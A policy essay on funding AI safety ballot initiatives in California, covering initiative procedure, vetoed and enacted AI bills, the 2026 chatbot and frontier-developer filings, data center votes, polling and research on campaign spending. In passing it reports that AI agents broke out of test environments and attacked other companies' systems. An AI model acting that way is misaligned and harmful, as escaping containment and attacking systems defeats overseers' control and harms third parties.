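# Ballot Initiatives as a Way to Fund AI Safety Policy

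## What a ballot initiative is and why AI safety donors consider one

A ballot initiative is a law or constitutional amendment that citizens propose by petition and decide in a binding popular vote. Twenty-four US states allow initiatives, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Switzerland, Taiwan and thousands of American cities allow them too. California adopted them in 1911, when reformers revolted against the railroads' control of the state legislature. Californians have voted on about 1,300 statewide measures since, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

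Some people who want stricter safety rules for artificial intelligence are now considering whether to fund ballot initiatives, especially in California. According to the preamble to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, so a rule made there reaches much of the industry. The governor also cannot veto an initiative, unlike a bill.

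### From draft to law in California

Anyone may write a proposed law and, as its proponent, file it with the state attorney general for a fee of $2,000, which the state refunds if the measure reaches the ballot. The public has 30 days to comment, and the attorney general writes the title and summary, the short official description that appears on the petitions. The proponent then has 180 days to collect signatures, which in practice means paying circulators. A measure that makes ordinary law needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which is more than half a million at recent turnouts. County officials check the signatures, usually by random sample, and the secretary of state certifies the measures that qualify at least 131 days before the election. Voters then approve or reject the text as it stands by a simple majority.

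A measure of this kind is an initiative statute. An initiative constitutional amendment changes the state constitution instead. It needs signatures equal to 8 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and only another popular vote can change it. Initiative statutes are also harder to change than ordinary laws, because the California legislature needs voter approval to amend them unless the measure says otherwise. The Hoover Institution notes that most modern measures do let the legislature make amendments, typically if they pass by two thirds and fit the measure's purpose. Drafters who expect hostile legislators tend to propose a constitutional amendment.

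Some states put the legislature in the middle. In an indirect initiative, which Massachusetts, Ohio and Utah use, a first and smaller batch of signatures sends the proposal to legislators. If they enact it, the matter ends there; if they do not, its sponsors collect more signatures and take it to the voters. A veto referendum starts from a law that the legislature has just passed, and asks voters whether to keep it. In a legislative referral there is no petition at all, since legislators put the measure on the ballot themselves. (Usage is loose. Many writers call any vote on something a government has drafted a referendum.)

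If two measures on the same ballot contradict each other and both pass, the one with more yes votes prevails wherever they conflict. Suppose 7 million voters approve a strict AI measure and 7.4 million approve a mild one. The mild measure then governs every point of conflict, even though a majority also approved the strict one. Opponents who doubt they can defeat a measure can therefore write a milder one, called a countermeasure, and try to win more yes votes for it.

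### What California's officials have done about AI

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. According to the 2025 article *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*, the bill would have made developers test large models for specific dangers, particularly models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill's text also required an independent audit every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it would curtail innovation, and formed a group of academics to advise on AI policy, the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters reported.

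SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, became law in September 2025. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described it as narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch", relying on transparency to keep the largest developers accountable. The Legislative Analyst's Office, in its review of one of the AI initiatives filed for 2026, describes the new duties as largely public reporting on what a model can do, its risks, and any safety incidents that have occurred. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry, with safety and liability provisions traded away.

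Bills on children's use of chatbots had a similar outcome. In 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring platforms to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Hours later, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), he vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

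By the end of 2025, Governor Newsom had vetoed two strong AI bills that the California legislature had passed. A donor could reasonably have concluded that the governor would block such bills even when the legislature supported them, but that conclusion became harder to defend in 2026.

On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The next day he signed 13 child-protection bills, including SB 1119, which covers children's use of chatbots, as did the bill vetoed in 2025. SB 1119 requires risk assessments, crisis protocols and independent audits, and by default limits a child to two hours of chatbot use a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The vetoed bill would instead have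 kept chatbots away from minors until companies could vouch for them.

The executive order followed on September 18. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as a response to the public alarm, one that revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before. The order puts no duty on any AI company. It sets deadlines in 2027 for state agencies to carry out the two laws on verification and auditing, and it gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law on at least four points:

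- placing independent verifiers inside the labs of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models;
- independent checks on the safety documents that these companies already have to file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular proof that it works;
- a wider definition of reportable incidents, to take in cases where a developer loses control of a system.

The agency's report came out on November 18 and went beyond those four. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement,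 in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The cap is a power held in reserve. *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, an appeal by AI Special Session for legislators to impose a cap now, quotes the report as saying "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a page of endorsements, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praises the report warmly but points out that it leaves legislators to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them. Those are large gaps, since a verifier whom the developer picks and pays has an obvious reason to be lenient.

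Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of this falls to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. In September, neither Becerra nor the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). By November, Becerra had called the report a starting point, said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety," and promised to work with the legislature from January on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

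Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported on December 1 that four legislators had already drafted bills based on the report's recommendations, and that Newsom planned another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for them. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and evaluations. Newsom would like a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately, but a new legislature takes its seats on December 7, and Becerra will more likely make the decision.

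California has enacted AI rules, and New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so the premise that elected officials reject AI rules is false. The weaker premise that officials act late, and often enact rules a large developer can accept, still holds. Anthropic supported the verification and auditing bills, and OpenAI backed the children's chatbot law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). These are only a handful of bills, and company support does not prove that a bill is weak. But nothing in the November report is law yet, and a bill can lose a lot before a governor signs it, as SB 53 recently did.

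California's next regular statewide general election is in November 2028, and Becerra's bills could be law well before then. For a donor, an initiative is therefore worth the difference between what the legislature enacts in the meantime and what voters would enact, which nobody can estimate until the bills have final texts. If the bills end up strong, an initiative on the same points would add little beyond protection against later repeal. If they end up weak, as SB 53 did, the 2025 argument for an initiative would apply again.

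### The general case, and its authors' doubts

The argument for using ballot initiatives predates the dispute over AI. Peter Hurford made it in a 2019 talk, *U.S. Ballot Initiatives as a Pathway for EA Policy*, and Hurford and Jason Schukraft made it at greater length in an essay for Rethink Priorities around the start of 2020. Both the talk and the essay addressed effective altruists (the "EA" in the talk's title), who try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

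Control over the text is probably the most important advantage of an initiative for AI policy. A lobbyist depends on what a friendly legislator agrees to introduce and what survives the legislative process. The sponsors of an initiative write the law themselves, and voters accept or reject it as written. That appeals to anyone who watched SB 53 lose its liability provisions. But initiatives also skip the committees that catch errors, and the Hoover Institution warns that the resulting mistakes get locked in.

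Hurford and Schukraft also argue that ballot initiatives are easier for newcomers, because legislators can handle only so many bills and favour the issues their constituents already care about, and a young organisation lacks the contacts to change their minds. This argument is weaker for AI in California, where senators are now drafting AI bills. Newcomers also still need a lot of money, since Hurford put the usual price of a campaign at $400,000 to $12 million, depending on the state and the measure.

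Employees and early investors in AI companies hold shares that have risen enormously in value, and some of them are very worried about AI safety. As they sell shares, they could pay for statewide campaigns that safety nonprofits could never have afforded. Those who keep some of their shares would have a stake in the companies that the measure regulates, or in their competitors, and opponents would probably point this out.

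An initiative can have an effect without passing, or even without a vote. Legislators who expect the public to approve a measure may prefer to pass their own version first. Hurford gives the example of Washington State, where the legislature passed a cage-free egg law in 2019 under the threat of an initiative. The economist John Matsusaka, quoted in the Rethink Priorities essay, concludes that much of direct democracy's effect is indirect in this way, so it can't be judged from the propositions on the ballot alone. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for anyone raising money, because it is rarely possible to show what a legislature would have done without the threat. Threats can also backfire. In 2014, Missouri legislators put a "right to farm" amendment on the ballot and voters narrowly passed it, which made later animal welfare initiatives there harder.

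Hurford and Schukraft say in their essay that they are not arguing that ballot initiatives are cost-effective, either in general or for any particular cause. They find campaign costs hard to predict, partly because opponents can sue at almost every stage. Of the 97 statewide initiatives approved between 2010 and 2018, they count 11 that legislators later repealed or amended against supporters' wishes. A campaign may raise awareness even if it loses, but it may also provoke opposition, and a public defeat shows legislators that the policy lacks support. Hurford and Schukraft suspect that for a movement on a winning streak, a loss would do more harm than another win would do good.

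Hurford and Schukraft's doubt about success applies most strongly to AI. The animal welfare victories that encouraged them met little opposition. Opponents of California's Proposition 12, a 2018 measure on the confinement of farm animals, spent $441,000, while supporters spent more than $13 million. Hurford and Schukraft feared that an industry would respond with overwhelming opposition once it felt seriously threatened. An AI safety measure might face that response on the first attempt, from much richer companies that already lobby on California's AI bills. They tentatively infer that modest campaigns may have a higher expected value than ambitious ones. That advice fits AI poorly, because the legislature has been passing modest rules without a ballot initiative.

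## AI on the ballot so far: the 2026 California filings, data center votes and polls

In late 2025 four sponsors filed five AI initiatives for California's November 2026 ballot, but none reached the voters. All five were initiative statutes, so each needed 546,651 valid signatures. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* puts the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature. Two of the filings were about children's use of chatbots. The other three would have regulated the companies that build advanced AI, which is closer to what AI safety donors want.

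### Rival measures on children and chatbots

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology, filed first. It had co-sponsored AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, Newsom objected that the bill was broad enough to amount to a ban for minors on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship. On October 22, Jim Steyer, the group's chief executive, filed the idea as a ballot initiative called the California Kids AI Safety Act.

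The measure was also broad. It would have barred companies from giving minors any AI product that posed an "unacceptable risk", including companion chatbots capable of encouraging a child to do harmful things, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025). Independent auditors would have evaluated products for safety, and the state would have published summaries of their reports. Injured children could have sued both AI and social media companies. Schools would have had to ban phones and other internet-enabled devices during school time. This provision was prominent enough that the title in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025) continues "Prohibits smartphones in schools."

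OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, responded to the initiative on December 5 by filing its own. The company's *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*, filed by the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk (2025), largely restated SB 243, the milder chatbot law that Newsom had signed that October. It would have repeated existing state requirements that chatbot companies tell minors they are talking to a machine, remind them every three hours to take a break, and keep a protocol for users who talk about suicide.

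A clause near the end was probably the reason for re-enacting an existing law. Under California's usual rule, the measure with more yes votes prevails only where two measures conflict. Hiltachk's clause treated any other measure on the same subject as wholly in conflict, mentioned the California Kids AI Safety Act by name, and voided whichever measure won fewer votes. Common Sense Media's text had a similar provision. OpenAI could therefore block the stricter measure, even if a majority approved it, by winning more votes for a law California already had. CalMatters reported that critics called the move manipulative. It was cheap to begin, but OpenAI would still have had to pay for signatures.

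On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, instead of campaigning against each other. Common Sense Media (2026) presented itself as the author and OpenAI as a supporter, and Steyer said that competing measures would only have confused voters. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that this trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate." OpenAI reportedly promised the campaign at least $10 million.

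Legally, the joint measure was an amendment to OpenAI's December filing. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which the law firm submitted on January 8, kept OpenAI's lawyer as the proponent. Only a proponent can withdraw an initiative or decide to go ahead with it, so Common Sense Media had given up its own measure for one it did not control.

The merged text's audit and data protection provisions came from the Kids AI Safety Act, and much of the rest came from OpenAI.

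| | Kids AI Safety Act (October 2025) | OpenAI's measure (December 2025) | Merged act (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for minors | Ban on those that pose an "unacceptable risk" | Permitted, with notices and break reminders | Permitted, with age estimation, safeguards and parental controls |
| Independent audits | Yes, with public summaries of each report | None | Yes, every year; full reports confidential |
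| Private lawsuits | Three times actual damages, or $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child, if greater | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, if greater, as in the 2025 law | Same as the 2025 law for that law's duties; none for the new duties |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | None | $1,000 per violation; $10,000 for willful or misleading conduct |
| Devices in schools | Ban during school time | No provision | No provision |
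| Later changes by the legislature | Simple majority | Two thirds, and only to further the measure's purposes | Two thirds, and only to further the measure's purposes |

The merged act would still have added a good deal to existing law. It would have required companies to assess risks to children every year and barred them from showing children targeted advertising. It would also have barred them from selling or sharing children's data without parental consent, except for "business purposes". But Common Sense Media lost the ban and the treble damages, and accepted a two-thirds rule in place of the simple majority in its own draft.

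The California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels the merged act an initiative statute, which requires fewer signatures than a constitutional amendment. The act would have changed the Business and Professions Code. Some press reports, including CalMatters', mistakenly described it as a constitutional amendment that needed 874,641 signatures. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected that putting such a law in the constitution would make it too hard to revise. His concern still partly applies, because the act's two-thirds rule would also have made revision hard.

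### The objections of child-safety groups

On February 4, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), writing for eight child safety and technology accountability groups, sent a list of objections to the chairs of four legislative committees. They objected mainly to the definition of "severe harm", which covered only "significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm, or threats of violence" and so excluded mental distress.

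The criticism is fair, though the text was less narrow than the critics suggest. It separately required companies to take reasonable steps against content that promotes eating disorders and outputs that make a child emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But it also limited the content rules to what was consistent with a company's documented "child safety risks", which it defined as risks of severe harm. A company's lawyers could have argued that this narrow definition limited the broader duties.

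Bennett and colleagues also objected to the enforcement rules. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, and a breach could not have supported a claim under the state's general law against unfair business practices. They read one clause as a broad bar on class actions, but it provides only that nothing in the attorney general's powers stops a child from suing individually, "and not as a class representative", under other state laws. That wording doesn't prohibit class actions, but it gives a court reason to conclude that the drafters meant to, and it is hard to see another reason for including it.

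Other objections hold up less well. Bennett and colleagues say that a company would have had to alert parents only if it was certain that a child "will" suffer harm, whereas the filed text asks for "a material risk that the child will suffer severe harm." They also suggest that OpenAI might escape the data rules as a nonprofit, which seems doubtful, since California had already agreed to let the company restructure. And the exemption for video game chatbots that they criticise was already in the 2025 law. (The Kids AI Safety Act would have removed it.)

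Their objection to the two-thirds rule matters most for anyone drafting an AI initiative. John Bennett, one of the signers, told reporters that advocates could not just come back in a year or two to deal with new dangers. The negotiating tactics also baffled him. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, Bennett said that sponsors usually file something extremely strong and then bargain it down with the legislature. He complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the groups that had worked together on earlier bills. Common Sense Media did not answer the specific points, but replied that no state would have a stronger or broader law on AI and children, whether voters or legislators enacted it.

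### From the dropped initiative to Adam's Law

The attorney general cleared the merged act for signature gathering on February 10. Two days later, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision not to pursue it and promised to oppose any bill that copied the act. OpenAI evidently left the filing open, because in March a coalition including the privacy group EPIC (2026) was still asking the company to withdraw it fully.

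By then, Common Sense Media would have struggled to return to its original measure. The secretary of state had recommended that campaigns submit signatures by April 17 if they wanted the quicker random-sample check. That left about nine weeks to collect more than half a million signatures, without OpenAI's money and possibly with OpenAI funding the opposition.

The subject moved to the legislature, which passed SB 1119. Its supporters call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks authored the bill. Like the merged act, it requires parental controls, limits on advertising to children, and a way to report incidents. Lecher reported that the company must alert the parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

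Adam's Law defines harm more broadly than the initiative did. According to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026), companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, including romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family. Child-safety groups had complained in February that the initiative would protect companies from liability for this sort of psychological harm. The legislature can also amend the law by an ordinary vote. Companies still had a say in the law. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic all took part in the talks, and Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law's duties on the ground that it does not allow users under 18.

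This could be read as a success for the threat of an initiative. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that SB 1119 builds partly on its "work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act." A year earlier the company had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws, so its support for a liability bill was a change of position.

A simpler explanation, though, is that SB 1119 met Newsom's objection to an earlier bill. The legislature had passed a strict chatbot bill in 2025, before anyone had filed an initiative. Newsom vetoed it, and his stated objection was that it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots. SB 1119 limited children's hours instead. The Raine case and other lawsuits had also increased the pressure to act. And OpenAI had abandoned the initiative about seven months before Newsom signed the bill, so no campaign was threatening anyone by then. The filings may have helped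 by drawing OpenAI into detailed discussion of what it could accept, but donors should not count Adam's Law as the result of an initiative.

### Three measures aimed at AI developers

Poornima Ramarao and a group called the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity filed a measure directed at companies that, like OpenAI, grew out of charities. Ramarao is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024. As first filed, the measure would have let a new state board reverse nonprofits' conversions to for-profit companies, as far back as January 2024. The amended version, in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), would have bound converted companies to agreements with the state and penalized a company that broke them at least the market value of everything it owned. Members of the public could have brought cases that the state was not pursuing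 and kept 25 to 50 percent of what they won.

Alexander Oldham filed two measures on December 1. One would have created a California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed experts to oversee frontier developers. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), each developer would have had to submit a yearly plan to protect against job losses, safety failures and loss of human control, and give notice before expanding what its systems could do. The commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances, issued emergency orders, and fined a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue. Executives who willfully broke the rules would have faced two to six years in prison.

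Oldham's other measure was harsher but covered fewer companies. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026) describes a commission with power over large AI companies that are nonprofits or public benefit corporations, which are legally committed to some public good alongside profit. Fines would have started at 5 percent of annual gross revenue and risen to as much as 100 percent for uncorrected violations. The coverage is odd from a safety point of view, because the rules would not have applied to developers that had never promised to benefit the public.

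All three measures would have given a state body some control over increases in AI capability. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits* (2026) and *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026) would have required a covered company to get approval before substantially expanding what its systems can do. No California law goes that far, although the state agency report of November 2026 recommends a reserve power to cap recursive self-improvement.

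The attorney general cleared all three for signatures on February 4. That gave their sponsors about ten weeks until the recommended April date, and a lack of money probably stopped them. Ramarao's coalition had published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin, Jeff Bezos and other rich people to pay for its campaign, which suggests it didn't already have $8 million. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* lists Oldham's public benefit measure as "not on the ballot."

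*AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that only 19 percent of the 2,152 initiatives submitted in California since the process began collected enough signatures. The failure of three apparently unfunded measures is therefore weak evidence about what a funded one could do. Nobody has yet run a serious campaign for a frontier AI initiative in California, so its chances with voters are untested.

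The chatbot measures also had an advantage that a frontier measure would lack. Klaus and colleagues point out that President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which aimed to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court, suggested leaving child safety to the states.

### Local votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, local voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 contests about data centers, the large computing sites that train and run AI models (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They had done the same in all six local votes earlier in the year. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

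In 27 of the November contests voters approved a limit or a statement of opposition:

- five complete bans on data centers;
- twelve partial bans, some of which covered only large sites;
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine;
- two zoning rules;
- two requirements for voter approval of large projects;
- one demand that developers seeking tax incentives give financial guarantees;
- two non-binding statements of opposition.

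In the other 13, voters rejected proposals to help data centers or express support for them, including seven non-binding statements of support. In total, nine of the 41 contests were advisory, and without them the record is still 31 of 32.

The 41 votes were not fully independent of one another. Ohio held 21 of them, and four of those were rezoning votes in one town, Wilmington. Measures also get onto local ballots mostly where opponents have already organised, so we can't infer from the results how an average American town would vote. Even so, such lopsided results across ten states show that many voters will reject an AI company's project near their homes.

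It is much less clear whether voters would support rules on AI models. The measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily. A person could support these limits on local development while having no opinion about the safety of AI models. The benefit of an independent audit of a frontier model is harder to picture than a building or a water bill, and it goes to everyone rather than to the people who live nearby.

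In 13 of the contests, the restrictive side won because people voted no, which doubtful voters tend to do. An AI safety initiative needs yes votes, so the 25 binding limits that voters approved are the better comparison. But the companies affected by those limits could often build in another town. They could not avoid a statewide rule on models so easily, so they would have far more reason to spend money on defeating it.

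The one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centers. Like most AI safety proposals, it was a procedural rule, which is less obviously appealing to angry residents than a ban. One small town doesn't establish a pattern, but a campaign might want to find out why the proposal lost.

### Polls, and why early support falls

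California polling is ambiguous even on children and chatbots, which ought to be the easiest subject. In the summer of 2025, Klaus and colleagues asked, "How concerned are you about family members using AI for social companionship." Forty-six percent of Californians were very or somewhat concerned, and 43 percent were not. Klaus and colleagues saw no clear mandate in either direction.

That question is a limited guide to how people would vote. It was about people's own families, and someone with no worries at home may still want rules for everyone else. It also came before the events of 2026, including the AI agents that broke out of test environments. In January 2026, Steyer gave a much more optimistic account, telling KQED that Common Sense Media's polling showed overwhelming support in every party for stronger AI protections for children. But sponsors choose which of their polls to talk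 about, and almost nobody opposes "stronger protections" as a general aim, whereas voters have to decide on a particular law.

The attorney general's title for the Ramarao measure, "Regulates certain nonprofit research organizations and associated for-profit entities", doesn't mention AI. The summary of Oldham's AI Safety Commission measure, in the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), ends with an estimated cost to the state of tens of millions of dollars a year, though it adds that fees and penalties would generally cover it. A donor who wants to know whether a measure can pass should have pollsters read out the full title and summary, including the cost estimate. The attorney general writes both only after a proponent files, so pollsters working earlier have to guess the wording.

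A good result in such a poll would still be only a starting point, because support for initiatives usually falls before the vote. People react mainly to a proposal's purpose when they first hear about it, but during the campaign they also learn about its costs, drafting errors and opponents. Klaus and colleagues report that Californians find initiatives too complicated and say they lack the information to choose well. Voters who are unsure generally vote no, since that leaves things as they are. Opponents therefore only have to raise doubts about the new law, without defending the present one, and money helps them do so.

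Suppose a poll finds 58 percent in favour, 27 percent against and 15 percent undecided. If a third of the undecided voters vote yes, the measure passes easily with 63 percent. But if opponents also persuade a quarter of the early supporters to vote no, its support falls by 14.5 points to 48.5 percent. The measure would then fail despite its 31-point lead in the poll, even if nobody's view of AI had changed. Only 35 percent of the 401 California initiatives that reached the ballot passed, and sponsors presumably thought most of them were popular when they paid for the signatures.

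Pollsters can test for some of this by reading respondents the strongest arguments on both sides and then asking the question again. For an AI measure, the opposing arguments should include some from people who want strict rules. Klaus and colleagues note that voters often decide by looking for names they trust among an initiative's supporters and opponents. If the merged chatbot act had gone to the ballot, those voters would have found child-safety groups on both sides.

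## Whether money passes or defeats ballot measures

Political scientists long believed that money could defeat a ballot measure but could rarely pass one. This would put AI safety donors at a disadvantage, because they would fund the yes campaign while AI companies funded the no campaign. Studies published since 2005 have mostly overturned this belief and suggest that supporters' money works about as well as opponents' money. But AI companies could afford to spend far more than the donors, and California's billionaires showed in 2026 that there are many ways to spend money against a measure.

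### The claim that only opposition money works

Daniel Lowenstein in 1982 and David Magleby in 1984 compared campaign budgets with election results and found that a large advantage in money helped opponents much more than it helped supporters. Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan found much the same in 1998, and wrote that "money spent by proponents in this arena is largely wasted." According to Stratmann's *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (2005), the view in the academic literature was still that money, if it had any influence at all, had it in opposing initiatives.

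Elisabeth Gerber's book *The Populist Paradox* (1999) separated economic groups, which have money but few grassroots supporters, from citizen groups. Gerber found that spending by economic groups did not help initiatives pass and may have hurt them. Later researchers disagree about what Gerber's results mean for citizen groups. *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2010) credits Gerber with showing that citizen groups' spending can help a measure, while *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2015) reads the effect as trivial. AI safety donors therefore can't assume that their spending will help an initiative pass just because the cause is good.

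Interest groups may have reasons to fund ballot measures even if their money doesn't help the measures pass. Gerber surveyed 156 interest groups, and many said they backed measures mainly to send a signal to legislators, draw attention to their agenda or satisfy their own members. Some AI safety donors might have similar aims, but a ballot campaign is an expensive way to pursue them.

The usual explanation for the pattern is that unsure voters tend to vote no, so opponents only have to raise doubts. This is plausible, but Lowenstein, whose data helped establish the pattern, rejected explanations based on confused voters or a general tendency to vote no, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues. Lowenstein suggested instead that the measures with the most expensive yes campaigns are the ones voters like least to begin with.

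### Why raw comparisons mislead

If Lowenstein was right, comparing budgets with results can't show how spending affects the vote. Donors often give to a candidate who is sure to win because they want influence later. A ballot measure's text is fixed, so donors have little reason to give to one that is already winning. Sponsors who have paid for signatures spend heavily when their measure is in trouble, and opponents save their money unless they have a real chance of defeating it. Big budgets therefore tend to go with bad results for the measure, even if every dollar has the effect its donor wanted.

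Suppose that money works equally well for both sides, and each $1 million moves the vote by one percentage point. Three measures reach the ballot:

| | Support before the campaign | Supporters spend | Opponents spend | Final yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 63% | $2 million | $3 million | 62% |
| Measure B | 55% | $8 million | $14 million | 49% |
| Measure C | 44% | $14 million | $11 million | 47% |

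A researcher who knows only the spending and the final votes will misjudge the effect of money, because the cheapest yes campaign won easily and the two expensive ones lost. Supporters of B and C spent $9 million more on average than supporters of A, and their measures did 14 points worse, as if each extra million had lowered the yes vote by 1.6 points. But measure C would have won only 33 percent of the vote without its supporters' $14 million. Opponents of B and C spent $9.5 million more than opponents of A and seem to have gained 1.5 points per million, which is half again the true effect.

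Some real measures have started with much less support than measure C. In 2004, the first Field Poll on Proposition 64, which limited lawsuits over unfair business practices, found 21 percent in favour. Businesses that stood to save millions of dollars paid for a large campaign, and the measure passed with 59 percent.

Many of the older studies also mixed initiatives with legislative referrals, which legislatures place on the ballot. Between 1976 and 2004, a California referral needed two thirds of both houses, so it usually had support from both parties. De Figueiredo and colleagues count 192 referrals in those years. Supporters spent an average of less than half a million dollars on each, and 70 percent passed. On the 137 measures that reached the ballot by petition, supporters spent an average of $3.6 million, and only 43 percent passed. (These amounts are in 1982–84 dollars, worth more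 than three times as much today.) Combining the two kinds adds many winners with little spending, which makes support spending look useless.

### Studies that correct for the bias

In *Is spending more potent for or against a proposition?*, Stratmann (2006) compared votes across places as well as across measures. Television stations serve separate regions, so voters in one part of California may see many more advertisements about a measure than voters elsewhere. Stratmann looked at advertising in five large media markets from 2000 to 2004 and at how each county voted, controlling for the county's general tendency to vote yes and each measure's general popularity. If a county that saw more advertisements in favour voted yes more often than those two factors predicted, Stratmann attributed the difference to the advertisements. Stratmann found that supporters' advertising was at least as effective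 as opponents'.

The method can't account for a county that especially likes or dislikes a particular measure. Farming counties might be unusually hostile to an animal welfare law, for example, and its sponsors might advertise more there or give up on them. De Figueiredo and colleagues criticise the study for this, and also point out that it covered only 18 initiatives and that television accounted for only 38 percent of the groups' spending.

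Their own study covers all reported spending on the 137 petitioned measures, eight of which were veto referendums, and includes the cost of collecting signatures. They first repeated the old analysis with the referrals included and reached the same conclusion. An extra $1 million from opponents cut a measure's chance of passing by 4.1 percentage points, while supporters' money made almost no difference.

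They then looked for something that affects spending but has no direct connection with a measure's popularity, and chose what industries stood to gain or lose. A casino owner who expects to gain hundreds of millions of dollars will pay for a campaign whether or not the public likes the idea. The three researchers read official summaries of each measure, separately graded the size and concentration of its economic effects, and took the middle grade. They used these grades to predict how much each side would spend, then tested whether the predicted spending changed the measure's chance of passing, a technique called instrumental variables.

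With this correction, an extra $100,000 from supporters raised the chance of passing by 1.43 percentage points, and the same amount from opponents lowered it by 1.90 points. These are 1982–84 dollars, so each $100,000 would be more than $300,000 today. Polls taken during some of the campaigns also suggested that both sides' spending moved public support.

The method assumes that an industry's stake affects the result only through the money it raises. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that industries can't vote, but voters may well turn against a measure because an industry would profit from it. If they often do, the study probably understates what supporters' money achieves. A bigger problem for AI safety donors is that the predictions fit badly when a wealthy individual or a grassroots group pays for a campaign, as de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge. An AI safety initiative would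 probably be funded in one of those ways.

Rogers and Middleton had the cleanest design because they could randomise. Before the 2008 election, a political committee called Defend Oregon planned to send voters a guide to Oregon's 12 statewide measures, recommending a yes on four and a no on eight. The researchers randomly assigned 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to receive nothing, with about 321,000 registered voters across all of them. Most households on the mailing list got one guide, in a progressive, moderate or conservative version depending on their likely politics. Oregon publishes results by precinct, so the researchers could compare real votes rather than rely on surveys.

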